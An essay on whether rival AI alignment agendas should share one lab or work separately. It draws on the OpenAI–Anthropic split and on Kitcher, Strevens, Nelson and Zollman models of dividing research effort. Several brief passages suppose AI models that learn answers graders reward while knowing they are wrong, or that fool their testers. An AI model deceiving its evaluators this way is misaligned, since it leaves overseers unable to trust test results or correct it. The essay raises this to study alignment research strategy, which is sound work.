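# Should Rival Alignment Agendas Share One Lab or Work in Separate Organizations?

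## What does it mean for alignment agendas to share a lab or to split?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. This is hard partly because developers shape a language model's behavior through training rather than writing it line by line. They train the model on a huge body of text, adjust it with further training, and only partly understand how the resulting billions of numerical settings work. Such a model can pass every test its developers think of and still behave badly in a situation they did not foresee. The stakes rise as people give AI systems longer and more important tasks.

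Frontier labs, the best known of which are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train models at or near the highest level of ability. Training them takes an enormous amount of compute, the chips and chip time used to train, run and study models. The same labs employ many alignment researchers, who share that compute with colleagues doing capability work, which is research and training meant to make models more able rather than safer.

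Alignment researchers disagree, sometimes sharply, about what makes alignment hard and which methods could solve it. An agenda is a research program built on one view of these questions. People with rival agendas can work as teams inside one company or set up separate organizations, and the choice plausibly affects which ideas get a fair trial. No study has tested this directly for alignment, so the evidence has to come from research on how scientists divide their labor, studies of firms, older research programs and the labs' own short history.

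### Three agendas and what divides them

In training on written principles, for example, developers describe in ordinary language how a model should behave, then train it toward that text. In Anthropic's early version, constitutional AI, the model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft against the principles and rewrites it, and an AI system does much of the grading that human raters would otherwise do. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model toward the answers that raters prefer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the weakness of RLHF in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*: raters look at a model only briefly, and what they like in the moment may not be what they want in the long term. Written principles make the target more explicit, but they don't settle whether training has changed the model's aims or only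 its answers on the test. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* gives the example of a student who is more intelligent than the teacher. The student can learn to write answers that earn high marks while knowing that they are wrong.

Interpretability researchers address that gap by studying a model's internal workings to learn whether it reaches a good answer for the right reason. Mechanistic interpretability is the ambitious form, an attempt to decode the algorithms that a model has learned. More modestly, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activity to detect, for example, when it is writing insecure code. Anthropic sees promise in probes because a model has trouble controlling its own internal activity. But researchers usually have to train a probe on artificial examples of bad behavior, so it may miss real cases.

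Researchers who favor non-agentic AI think the danger comes from systems that pursue goals in the world, so they want to build a system that explains and predicts but takes no actions of its own. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, works on this. The obvious objection is that customers want agents, and that someone can turn a good predictor into an agent by connecting its predictions to actions.

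A lab could do some of all three. They are rivals partly because they compete for people and chips, and partly because researchers disagree about evidence. Some think that a method which works on current models will mostly carry over to much more capable ones. If so, experiments should show fairly quickly which agendas are good, wherever the researchers work. Others think the failures that matter will appear only in systems capable enough to fool their testers, which would make success today weak evidence. If they are right, the dispute could last for years and whoever allocates the chips would have to rely on judgment, so the case for caring about organization is much stronger.

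### The four arrangements

Researchers with different agendas can end up in any of these:

- A single-agenda lab trains frontier models and puts nearly all of its alignment effort behind one approach.
- A mixed lab also trains frontier models, but keeps several agendas going under one management.
- Separate frontier labs each train their own models, and each backs its own agenda or mix of agendas.
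- Specialist groups do alignment research without training a frontier model. They study open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, or use whatever access a frontier lab grants them.

In practice the distinction is blurry, and it is hard to find a frontier lab that pursues only one agenda. Anthropic clearly pursues several. Besides interpretability, its Alignment Science team lists AI control (safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to cause harm), scalable oversight (supervising systems on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided) and several more. The team also writes that it would like to see progress in many of these directions but lacks the capacity to invest in them itself, so a lab can be open to an agenda without putting any resources into it.

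Amodei's warnings about division inside a company concern its mission, not its methods. He told Fridman that a company of "fiefdoms", each optimizing for its own thing, finds it very hard to get anything done. In Fortune he contrasts Anthropic with unnamed AI companies where, he says, employees work against one another. A lab could in principle hold everyone to one purpose and still fund three ways of reaching it.

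### How Anthropic came out of OpenAI

The best-documented split in the field produced Anthropic. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit lab, and Amodei joined it the following year. By 2020 it did both capabilities and alignment research. Amodei recalls that he and his collaborators built GPT-2 and GPT-3, early large language models, while also working on RLHF, interpretability, and debate and amplification, which are schemes for using AI systems to help people judge AI systems. In December 2020 he and six colleagues announced at an all-staff video meeting that they were leaving to start a safety-focused organization. They founded Anthropic in 2021.

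Amodei has explained the departure himself in several interviews. Nearly everything else, including the scene at that meeting, comes from journalists. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the *Wall Street Journal* interviewed current and former employees of both companies for an investigation that the Greek news outlet To Vima also carried. Kevin Roose interviewed more than 150 people for a September 2026 article in *The Atlantic*. 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* and 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026) relay Roose's article in Chinese.

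Splitting two groups of researchers into separate companies changes who sets budgets, who sees results, who owns the model, and who can leave. The OpenAI case includes an example of each.

Inside one lab, management decides how to divide people, money and compute among rival approaches, and a researcher who disagrees has to persuade someone. In November 2019 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the board about Amodei's promotion to vice president of research. According to To Vima, Altman added that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in" when others wanted to back them. A lab does not need that promise from a competitor. A year later Amodei set stronger conditions for staying. He insisted on reporting directly to the board, and as 龙 relays Roose's account, he also asked for a safety-team veto over new product releases, knowing that Altman would probably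 refuse. Leaving gave the group control of its own budget, but it had to raise the money. Before the split, 量子位 reports, the founders were already using a secret Slack channel to work out which researchers to take, where to find money and how many chips they would need.

At OpenAI, company boundaries did not fully determine who could see research. Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), relaying a long report in *The Information*, describes how Amodei pushed for "information hazard" reviews, which screen findings that could do harm if they spread. He also made much of his team's code and many of its Slack channels private, so colleagues on other teams could not see that work, even though OpenAI still encouraged staff to share research openly. The group that left OpenAI negotiated the right to take some internal research documents with it.

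A split probably has its greatest effect through ownership of the model. GPT-3 stayed with OpenAI, although Amodei had led the team that built it. 龙 recounts that OpenAI removed the seven from the meeting, cancelled their email and Slack accounts and locked their laptops remotely. When they met by video a few hours later, they had no computers, no chips and no data. For alignment researchers, the loss is in model access, meaning whether they may query a model, inspect its internals, retrain it or see its training data. Training on written principles requires the right to retrain the model and interpretability requires access to its internals, but an ordinary customer account provides little of either.

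The founders negotiated the terms of their departure, a process they called "the divorce". For a few weeks they could recruit the OpenAI staff they wanted, after which neither side would poach from the other for a year. Both sides also signed a promise not to disparage each other in public. The seven had bargaining power because together they could start a lab. A lone researcher usually can't, but can move to a second lab once one exists. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for aligning future, much more capable systems, moved to Anthropic in 2024. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) quotes his complaint that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People leave Anthropic too. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) describes the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies on pretraining,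 the first and largest stage of training a model. Fear of departures may make managers listen more to staff who object, but actual departures may leave the lab with fewer of those staff.

### Vision, trust, power and credit

Amodei's own explanation has stayed fairly consistent. He told Fridman that he wanted a different way of handling powerful AI. He denied that the founders left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because they opposed selling products, noting that he had worked on commercializing GPT-3 himself. He called it "incredibly unproductive" to argue with someone else's vision and said it was better to take people you trust and run a "clean experiment". NDTV quotes him saying that OpenAI talked a lot about building AI the right way but had not convinced him that it was serious. In a Bloomberg interview that Business Today quotes, he asked why anyone would argue "when you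 don't have the same vision and you don't trust them". The Decoder gives the most specific account, reporting that he left because he had lost trust in the leaders' sincerity, not because of technical disagreements, after seeing that people at the top made the key decisions on governance, safety studies and releases.

The reporters also write a good deal about trust. In 2017 OpenAI's leaders discussed raising money by selling governments rights to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that matches people across most mental work. Amodei warned colleagues by email that the plan would feed an arms race. OpenAI later told *The Atlantic* that it had never considered selling AGI to any country. Amodei also came to believe that Altman had misled him about a clause in the company's charter, under which OpenAI would stop competing with a safer AGI project and assist it. Amodei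 wanted the Microsoft deal to protect that clause, and he did not believe Altman when he said Microsoft would not agree.

But To Vima also describes a contest over power and credit. Amodei fought to keep Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and later its president, off the language-model project. His sister Daniela, who was co-leading it, offered to step down rather than let Brockman in. Amodei told people that Altman underplayed his role, and got angry when Altman and Brockman arranged to meet Barack Obama without telling him. When Amodei was promoted in 2019, he was promised publicity equal to that of two co-founders. In 2020 the executives wrote peer reviews of one another, and Brockman's, which accused Daniela of abusing her power through bureaucracy, set off another fight. At the end, Amodei said he could not work with Brockman.

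None of these accounts is neutral. Amodei is speaking years after the event as the head of a company that sells itself as the safer choice, and the non-disparagement promise may have shaped what the founders said in public. The reporters rely heavily on people who lived through the quarrel and presumably took sides. The accounts also conflict on one point, as 龙 lists resentment of OpenAI's commercial turn among Amodei's grievances, while Amodei denies that it drove him out. The safety motive and the power motive are also hard to separate, because someone who thinks the wrong people control a dangerous technology has a principled reason to want control of it.

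More importantly, by Amodei's account, the founders did not leave over a technical agenda. They took their methods with them, so the two labs went on to use closely related ones. The split is therefore good evidence of how a boundary between labs affects budgets, results, models and careers, but weak evidence that separate labs pursue more varied ideas. Calling it a "clean experiment" also overstates the case, because the staff, funding, leadership and rules all changed at once.

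Separation did not end the argument either. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, relays an Axios report of rifts over alignment inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, based on more than two dozen interviews with anonymous sources. Some researchers hold that people will always be able to control AI models, while others want all new training to stop. OpenAI's board also approached Amodei about merging the two companies while it was trying to replace Altman, but Palazzolo, in *Anthropic Goes It Alone*, reports that the idea did not get very far.

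### A yardstick for comparing arrangements

Shared and separate labs should be compared by how much reliable alignment knowledge they produce, meaning findings that hold up when other people repeat them, carry over to more capable models, and show which methods fail as well as which ones work. Valuations don't help with this comparison, and paper counts help little. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and closed its first day worth about $1.27 trillion, according to 钛媒体's *硅谷最昂贵的一场分手*, but investors were not pricing alignment research. Agreement between two teams is stronger evidence when they started from different assumptions. If both relied on the same mistaken assumption, the result is a correlated failure, in which several approaches fail for the same reason.

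Each arrangement also brings capability work, which has to be weighed against that gain. The lab Amodei had in mind in 2021 was a research group of about 50 people. It now employs thousands and trains some of the most capable models in the world, and a second frontier program is itself expensive. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that generative AI might not have taken off so quickly without the rivalry. Nobody can test this, but the rivalry does seem to have sped up generative AI.

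Amodei replies that a rival lab can start a "race to the top". He argues that when the lab does something well, other companies copy it, and that they change more readily this way than they would if an employee argued for the change. But competitors also copy products and pace. Goldman notes that Anthropic revised its safety policy so that it would no longer unilaterally hold back from developing a model merely because it did not yet know how to make that model safe.

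Delay is the other drawback, though whether it does harm depends on what is delayed. A new lab spends its first months on hiring, fundraising and rebuilding tools, which holds up alignment results. Quarrels inside a shared lab take time too, but some of them hold up capability work instead. Z Finance relays that before OpenAI had begun training GPT-3, Amodei's safety team worried that the model might reach AGI, and that this delayed Microsoft's $1 billion investment by months. By this measure, slower alignment research is a loss, but slower capability work can be a gain if researchers use the extra time to learn something about alignment.

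## When does it pay to pursue rival approaches at once?

Putting people on a second agenda takes them away from the best one. Whether that is worth it depends mostly on how much the best agenda would gain from the extra help, and on how likely the second is to work if the best one fails.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) starts with a fable about chemists who want the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives any one chemist the better chance, so every chemist uses it, and "they are still working on the problem". Each chemist's choice was sensible, but as a result nobody tried building models.

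In his model an approach with n people on it succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the ceiling, the chance of success with unlimited effort, and k sets how quickly extra people bring the approach up to that ceiling. The first few people help a lot and later ones add little. For N people and two approaches that cannot both succeed, the best number to put on the more promising one is

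n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

and it pays to split whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. So a split is more likely to pay if there are many people, if the approaches respond quickly to effort, or if their ceilings are close. Everyone can agree that one approach is worse and still have good reason to want somebody working on it.

### Ten groups and two approaches

Suppose ten research groups each choose between approaches A and B, and the field needs only one approach to work. If n groups work on an approach, its probability of success is 0.6(1 − e^(−0.5n)) for A and 0.3(1 − e^(−0.5n)) for B, and the two outcomes are independent.

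With all ten groups on A, the chance of success is about 0.60. But the tenth group adds less than 0.003 to that, and moving it to B would give B a 0.12 chance of success. With six groups on A and four on B, A succeeds with probability 0.570 and B with probability 0.259, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.430 × 0.741), or about 0.68. No other split does better. Kitcher's formula gives a similar answer, 5.7 groups on A, even though he assumes that the two approaches never both succeed.

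It is optimistic to assume that A and B fail independently. Suppose both rely on the idea that methods which work on current models will carry over to much more capable ones, and there is a 0.2 chance that this idea is false and both fail together, the correlated failure described earlier. Every figure then falls by a fifth, so putting everything on A gives 0.48 and the six-four split gives 0.55. The gain from spreading shrinks from 8.6 percentage points to 6.9.

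That calculation adds the flaw to the existing risks. It may be more realistic to treat the flaw as one of the reasons the ceilings were only 0.6 and 0.3. Each approach then keeps its original chance of success, the flaw accounts for some of the failures, and the gain drops to about 5 points.

| Groups on A / B | Independent outcomes | Flaw as an extra risk | Flaw already in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
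| 10 / 0 | 0.596 | 0.477 | 0.596 |
| 8 / 2 | 0.667 | 0.534 | 0.639 |
| 7 / 3 | 0.679 | 0.543 | 0.645 |
| 6 / 4 | 0.682 | 0.545 | 0.645 |
| 5 / 5 | 0.674 | 0.540 | 0.637 |

If the flaw in the last column had a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.2, it would account for every case in which A fails despite unlimited effort. B would then almost never succeed where A failed, and the best plan would be to put all ten groups on A.

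The number of agendas matters less than whether they would fail for different reasons. One lab that funds two agendas with different assumptions is better protected than two labs that make the same mistake. Working in separate organizations doesn't guarantee that researchers will take different approaches. Anthropic's founders, for example, took their methods with them when they left OpenAI. As Dasgupta and Maskin observe in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987), many of the possible ways to attack a scientific problem are public knowledge, so rivals can easily pick the same ones.

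### Why would anyone work on the worse approach?

A planner could assign four groups to B. Kitcher also considers a community of "ruthless egoists" with no planner, where everyone wants to win a prize. If an approach succeeds, everyone working on it has an equal chance of winning. As more people join an approach, each person's chance of winning if it succeeds gets smaller, so the less promising approach eventually becomes attractive.

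In the example, if groups split their approach's expected credit equally and each group seeks the largest share, seven end up working on A and three on B. Each group on A then expects 0.083 of a prize and would expect only 0.065 if it switched. Each group on B expects 0.078 and would expect 0.074 if it switched, so no group has a reason to switch. The field's chance of success is about 0.68, almost exactly the highest possible.

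Science usually rewards whoever makes a discovery first, however close the others were. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens explains this priority rule as a way of allocating effort among research programs. Researchers weigh a program's odds of success against the credit they can expect if it succeeds, so they don't all join the favorite. Compared with rewarding researchers for how much they improve their own program's chances, the priority rule sends more of them to the program with greater potential. Strevens argues that this brings the community closer to the best division of researchers between programs.

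But the result depends on how the race works. Suppose the ten groups compete for a single prize, which the groups on the winning approach share equally. If A and B are equally likely to finish first when both work, eight groups choose A and two choose B, and the chance of success is 0.667. If A would always finish first, all ten choose A.

Credit can also go to the wrong people. Rubin and Schneider, in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, point out that scientists tend to credit whoever they first hear about, which favors the well connected. They simulated 100 scientists who started at the best split, with 70 on one program and 30 on the other. Newcomers joined the program where people from their own social group had been getting credit, and the community quickly drifted away from the best split. Heesen, in *The credit incentive to be a maverick*, models scientists who trade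 off impact, probability of success and speed, and finds that those who maximize credit do not form particularly effective communities. Competition can also bring in too many researchers. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a model in which some duplication is worthwhile under uncertainty, but competing firms may duplicate too much because too many of them enter.

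This reasoning is hard to apply to alignment because a prize needs a recognizable winner. Kitcher assumes that everyone can tell whether an answer is correct. That assumption is reasonable for a molecule, but it is one of the main points of dispute in alignment.

The same problem affects his separate argument about rival theories, which arguably fits alignment agendas better because they include claims about what makes alignment hard. Suppose exactly one of two theories is true, the better-supported one with probability q₁ and its rival with probability q₂. If everyone commits to the first, the community gains u₁ if that theory is true and loses u₁ if it is false, so the expected value is (q₁ − q₂)u₁. If the community gives both theories a fair chance, then with probability p the true one overcomes its problems while the other doesn't. Settling the dispute this way is worth u₂, which is less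 than u₁ because some effort went into the false theory. Dividing the effort is better if pu₂ is greater than (q₁ − q₂)u₁.

With odds of 0.55 to 0.45, p at one half and u₂ worth half of u₁, dividing effort between two theories is worth 0.25u₁, while committing to the likelier one is worth only 0.10u₁. With odds of 0.8 to 0.2, committing is worth much more than dividing. But Kitcher assumes that a false theory never overcomes all its problems. Researchers who expect capable systems to fool their testers think false theories will often appear to overcome them. If they are right, pursuing both agendas at once would do much less to settle which is correct.

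### Too thin a spread

In the cases so far, the first person to work on an approach has been the most useful. Kitcher also considers approaches that need a critical mass, where progress is slow at first, speeds up as people join and then levels off. If an approach needs m groups to reach its maximum chance of success, p, then its chance with n groups is p(3(n/m)² − 2(n/m)³) until n reaches m.

This can reverse the advice. With the ceilings still at 0.6 and 0.3, if each approach needs five groups, an even split of the ten reaches both ceilings and gives a 0.72 chance that at least one works. If each needs all ten, a six-four split gives only 0.45, against 0.60 for putting everyone on A. Spreading the groups out does more harm when there are more agendas. With ten approaches, each with a ceiling of 0.3 and each needing five groups, putting one group on each gives a 0.27 chance that at least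 one works, while putting five groups on each of two gives 0.51.

Different alignment agendas probably follow different curves. A theorist can make progress alone, but a team that wants to retrain frontier models needs engineers and a lot of compute before it learns much. A lab with ten alignment teams could have too few chips for any of them to test its idea properly.

Critical mass also discourages researchers from leaving the favored approach on their own. Suppose 100 researchers work on A, and either approach needs 30 people to reach its highest chance of success. Someone who moves to B alone has about a 0.001 chance of the prize, compared with 0.006 for staying. If 30 move together, each has a 0.01 chance. Kitcher therefore sees some value in laboratory directors who can move their staff with them from one method to another. He calls these laboratories "fiefdoms", a word Amodei uses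 as a warning.

*A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) discusses a finding by the economists Brock and Durlauf that a scientific community can get locked in to an inferior theory when theories become more attractive as more scientists adopt them. It also points out that Kitcher and Strevens take the list of approaches as given, even though inventing a new approach draws on the same labor as developing an old one. If all ten groups work on A and B, none is free to look for a third approach.

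### Choosing after the cheap stage

A planner can run several projects through the early, cheaper stages, learn from them, and only then choose. The economist Richard Nelson studied this strategy for RAND, a research organization that worked on Air Force policy, in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), and followed it with a journal article in 1961. He finds the case for parallel projects clearest when the technical advance is large, the best design is very uncertain, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime program to build an atomic bomb, also ran rival methods in parallel.

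Suppose each design would cost about $100 million to complete, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and a $5 million prototype reveals a design's true cost. If the costs are independent and normally distributed, the cheaper of two designs will cost on average about $11 million less than a single design would, which is more than twice the cost of the second prototype. A third prototype saves another $5.6 million on average, slightly more than it costs, but a fourth saves less than $4 million, so three are worth building. Fewer are worth building when design costs are less uncertain or prototypes are more expensive.

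For alignment, the prototypes are experiments on small or current models, and the expensive stage is relying on a method in a frontier system. This seems to fit Nelson's conditions well, provided the early results predict the later ones. If the important failures appear only in very capable systems, early experiments are much less informative. A planner would then have to keep several agendas going well into the expensive stage or choose one with little evidence. Trying the agendas one after another would save money but take longer, and capability work would continue in the meantime.

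### Nobody knows the curves

Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, object that Kitcher and Strevens assume every scientist knows what everyone else is working on and how each project's chance of success depends on the number of people working on it. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between two projects with the same maximum chance of success, one of which needed more people to reach it. When the scientists could see everyone's choices, they divided themselves much as Strevens predicts. When they could see only their neighbors' choices, they crowded onto the easier project. Nobody worked on the harder project when the scientists' range of vision was below 7 units, compared with the roughly 24 needed to see the whole community.

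Disagreement about the curves did less damage. When scientists disagreed about how easy the projects were, 1 to 7 percent of them ended up on the wrong project, or up to about 12 percent when the gap between the projects was wider. The direction of the error also varied. In a community of 50, about 17 percent wrongly moved to the harder project, so it is hard to say which agendas a small field like alignment would neglect.

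Muldoon and Weisberg also ask what it could mean for a project to have a 0.6 chance of success. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly released, had no chance of discovering how burning works, however many of them worked on it. A chance between zero and one is therefore best understood as a bet, and informed people will bet differently, as alignment researchers do.

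This weakens any claim that six-four is the right split, but it strengthens the case for pursuing both approaches. Suppose a planner knows that one approach has a ceiling of 0.6 and the other 0.3, but doesn't know which is which. Putting all ten groups on one approach gives an average chance of success of 0.45. An even split gives 0.67 whichever approach has the higher ceiling. That is a gain of 23 points, much more than the 9 points in the original example, though the shared flaw would reduce this gain too.

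### Several partial solutions

The most serious mismatch is probably the assumption that one winner is enough. A safe system may need training that gives it good aims, interpretability to check that the training worked, and control measures in case the check was wrong. If the field needs both A and B, putting everyone on A gives no chance of success, and the best split is five-five, with a 0.15 chance that both succeed. Correlation then has the opposite effect, because for given individual chances, approaches that tend to succeed together are more likely to all succeed.

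Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, think most science is less like a race to one discovery than like work on a topic where different approaches can each produce valuable results. The search for the structure of DNA ended once it was found, but when chemists made new DNA building blocks, one group put them into a strand and another calculated their electronic properties. Weisberg and Muldoon simulated this kind of research as scientists exploring a grid of 10,201 possible approaches, where the valuable ones formed two hills. The scientists could see only what they or others had already explored.

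Ten simulated scientists who ignored one another found both peaks in 95 of 100 runs, though often slowly. Even 200 "followers", who moved toward the best approach that others had already tried nearby, found both peaks in only 12 percent of runs. "Mavericks", who avoided approaches that others had taken, did far better than either group, and adding some to a population of followers made the followers more productive. But research on this grid uses no resources, and scientists learn an approach's true value as soon as they try it. A real maverick can spend two years and a lot of compute on a dead end, so the size of the maverick advantage shouldn't be taken too literally.

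An essay written at the alignment company Conjecture, *When do we want all our research eggs in the same paradigm basket?*, makes a case for pluralism using an example from the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang. Nineteenth-century chemists could not explain why an electric current through water produced hydrogen at one electrode and oxygen at the other, some distance away, and they kept several incompatible theories in use for decades. Svante Arrhenius eventually combined ideas from three of them: charged ions from one, a break with purely electrostatic reasoning from another, and from the third the idea that molecules break apart on their own. If chemists had settled on one theory early, he could not have reached his answer by that route.

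The essay distinguishes between trying different approaches to a problem and trying different ways to make the problem concrete, and argues that both are likely to be useful. It argues that letting people work on different problems is riskier, because some problems will be easier and researchers will drift toward them. It calls this "Avoiding The Hard Bit", a phrase it attributes to the alignment researcher John Wentworth. This seems a real danger in alignment, where a team can publish steadily on a tractable question that has little to do with controlling a very capable system.

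The essay's historical cases are suggestive, but they were chosen to illustrate its argument, and some count against it. By its own account, comparative linguists reconstructed much of the parent language of the Indo-European family with essentially one method. The essay also sets aside money, social structure and psychology, which make up most of the difference between sharing a lab and working in separate organizations.

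### One manager or ten independent groups

In the worked example, a manager who knew the curves would split the researchers six to four between the two approaches, while independent groups chasing credit would settle at seven to three. The manager's split is better by only 0.2 percentage points, whereas pursuing both approaches instead of one gains 8.6, so in this example it hardly matters who employs the researchers.

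But the example leaves out nearly everything an employer does. Kitcher's planner is a "philosopher-monarch" who judges theories unerringly, whereas the head of an alignment lab has strong opinions and limited chips. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions, as well as individual incentives, can shape how scientists divide among approaches, and that training and recruitment matter because it is hard in practice to move scientists from one method to another. How long several approaches survive before a community settles on one, a period known as transient diversity, also depends on who sees whose results. The models give good reasons to keep four groups on B, but they leave out the facts about organizations that determine whether a manager who doubts B would keep funding those groups, or whether competing labs would leave A once it got crowded.

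## Do rival groups do better when they share less?

The chemists in Kitcher's fable know how promising each approach is, but real researchers usually have to find out by trying, and they learn much of it from other people's results. If everyone in a field hears the same discouraging result at once, they may drop an approach that deserved more time.

The usual example of a shared result misleading a field is the peptic ulcer. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients, but he had used a stain that shows the ulcer-causing bacterium poorly. According to Wu and O'Connor's *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (2022), his study persuaded researchers that stomach acid caused ulcers, and Robin Warren and Barry Marshall overturned that view only in the 1980s.

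### Four researchers and a better treatment

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, starts with four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, who understand an old treatment well. A new treatment is better, but they don't know that. They put the chance that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 respectively. Each works on whichever treatment looks better to them, so C and D test the new one. A and B stay with the old one, so their own work produces no evidence about the new one.

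Suppose a test of the new treatment gives a discouraging result with probability 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, each discouraging result multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. If the new treatment is better, C and D both get discouraging results with probability 0.16. If everyone hears about both results, D's odds fall from 1.94 to 0.86, a probability of 0.46, and the other three end up lower still. All four then prefer the old treatment, so nobody tests the new one and no further evidence can change their minds. If D had not heard about C's result, D would still have favored the new treatment, at about 0.56, and would have run another test.

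Suppose the tests continue on the same terms. If the four share everything, they abandon the better treatment once discouraging results outnumber encouraging ones by two, which happens with probability (2/3)², or 0.44. If C and D never see each other's results, C gives up on falling one result behind (probability 2/3) and D on falling two behind (probability 4/9), so the chance that both give up is only 8/27, or 0.30. But even when D succeeds, C may have quit and A and B have heard nothing, so D still has to tell them eventually.

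### Why sparse networks are slower

Zollman then simulated larger groups. The old method succeeds half the time. The new one succeeds 50.1 percent of the time, but the researchers don't know whether its rate is 50.1 or 49.9 percent. They start with random beliefs about which method is better. In every round, each researcher tries the method they prefer 1,000 times, then updates on their own results and their neighbors' results.

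Zollman compared three networks. In a ring, each researcher sees the results of two neighbors. A wheel adds one researcher in the middle who is connected to everyone, and in a complete network everyone sees everyone's results. In 10,000 runs at each group size, the ring settled on the better method most often and the complete network least often, but the ring also took much longer. Zollman then tested every possible network of up to six people. The best predictor of success was the share of possible links that existed, with a lower share being better. In four of the five most reliable six-person networks, removing any link would have split the group in two.

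Unlucky results spread more slowly in a sparse network. After disappointing results, about four times as many people switched methods in the complete six-person network as in the most reliable one. When only one person was still working on the better method, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody working on it by the next round. Sparse groups take so long to agree because good results also spread slowly.

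In this model, sharing less protects only against dropping a good new method too soon. If the new method is worse, the researchers always find out, because anyone who still believes in it keeps testing it. Sharing less then just delays the discovery.

### Isolated and stubborn

A group can also keep pursuing several approaches if its members are hard to persuade. In a later version of the model, each researcher starts as though they had already seen α successes and β failures of a method. Their initial estimate of its success rate is α/(α + β), and after s successes in n trials it becomes (α + s)/(α + β + n). After seeing 400 successes in 1,000 trials, a researcher who started with α = β = 2 lowers their estimate from 0.5 to 0.40, while one who started with α = β = 3,500 lowers it only to 0.49.

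In groups of seven with weak starting beliefs, the ring did best, as before. With very strong starting beliefs, the order reversed, and the complete network became the most reliable because nobody gave up early and everyone eventually saw enough evidence to change their minds. Members of the ring needed just as much evidence but saw far less of it, and some groups were still divided when the simulation stopped after 10,000 rounds. Isolation or stubbornness alone can prevent a premature consensus, but the two combined can prevent any consensus. Transient diversity is called "transient" because the variety has to last long enough for a fair test and then end.

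This is a worry for alignment because researchers who leave a lab to start another around their own agenda are presumably among that agenda's firmest believers. If the labs also share little, the field has the combination that did worst in the model.

### How far the result holds

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with a much wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times each. They found that sharing less helps only when there are few researchers, each collects little data at a time, and the two methods are nearly equally good, all of which make learning hard.

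The gap between the methods matters because misleading results are more common when it is small. When the better method succeeds 50.1 percent of the time, about 46 percent of 1,000-trial batches give fewer than 500 successes, which makes it look like the worse method. That share falls to a quarter at a success rate of 51 percent and to about 5 percent at 52.5 percent. In groups of ten, the ring's advantage over the complete network was less than 2 percentage points when the better method succeeded 51 percent of the time, and it was gone at 52.5 percent.

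Larger groups also have less to gain from sharing less. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network was right in 99.12 percent of runs and needed 20 rounds on average. The ring was right every time but needed 1,977 rounds. Few people would accept that delay to gain less than one percentage point of accuracy, especially while capability work continues.

Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the ring do worse than the complete network in Zollman's model, so his result holds within its range. But they point out that it is odd to advise researchers to share less data exactly when good data are scarce. They prefer remedies that let everybody use all the data. Some researchers could keep testing both methods even when one looks worse, or the field could demand more evidence before it drops a method.

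Alignment is plausibly in the range where sharing less helps, because few teams work on any one agenda, experiments on frontier models are expensive, and early results don't clearly show which agenda is better. But the model fits alignment only loosely. It assumes that work on one method reveals nothing about the other, whereas interpretability researchers may learn whether someone else's training method worked. It also assumes that one team's bad luck is independent of another's. If every team relies on tests that a capable AI model can fool, their results will all mislead in the same direction, and keeping the teams apart won't help.

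The researchers in Zollman's model are also short-sighted: they always work on whatever looks best today. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2022), in *Experimentation in Networks*, model people who look ahead and so have a reason to let their neighbors do the experimenting. As the network gets denser, each person experiments less and the group produces less information in total. People are still best off at an intermediate density, because discoveries reach fewer of them in a sparse network.

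Together, the models support transient diversity better than they support secrecy. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Moser, Pérez Velilla and colleagues, 2024) reviews several families of models and argues that anything that keeps a variety of solutions in play for longer improves the final answer but takes more time. Sparse networks can do this, as can starting from more varied ideas, searching in different ways, and being reluctant to switch. The exceptions are mostly problems simple enough to solve by trial and error and teams whose incentives conflict. The reviewed models also assume that everyone agrees on how good a solution is. Rival alignment labs have partly conflicting incentives and often disagree about what counts as a good result, so the principle is less well supported for them.

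### Experiments with people

Experiments have given conflicting answers.

Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people looked for the most rewarding spot on a two-dimensional map. They tested eight communication networks on a problem with features that supposedly favor slow communication. Groups in which information spread quickly still did better. People who shared information also did better than people who searched alone, because good solutions could spread.

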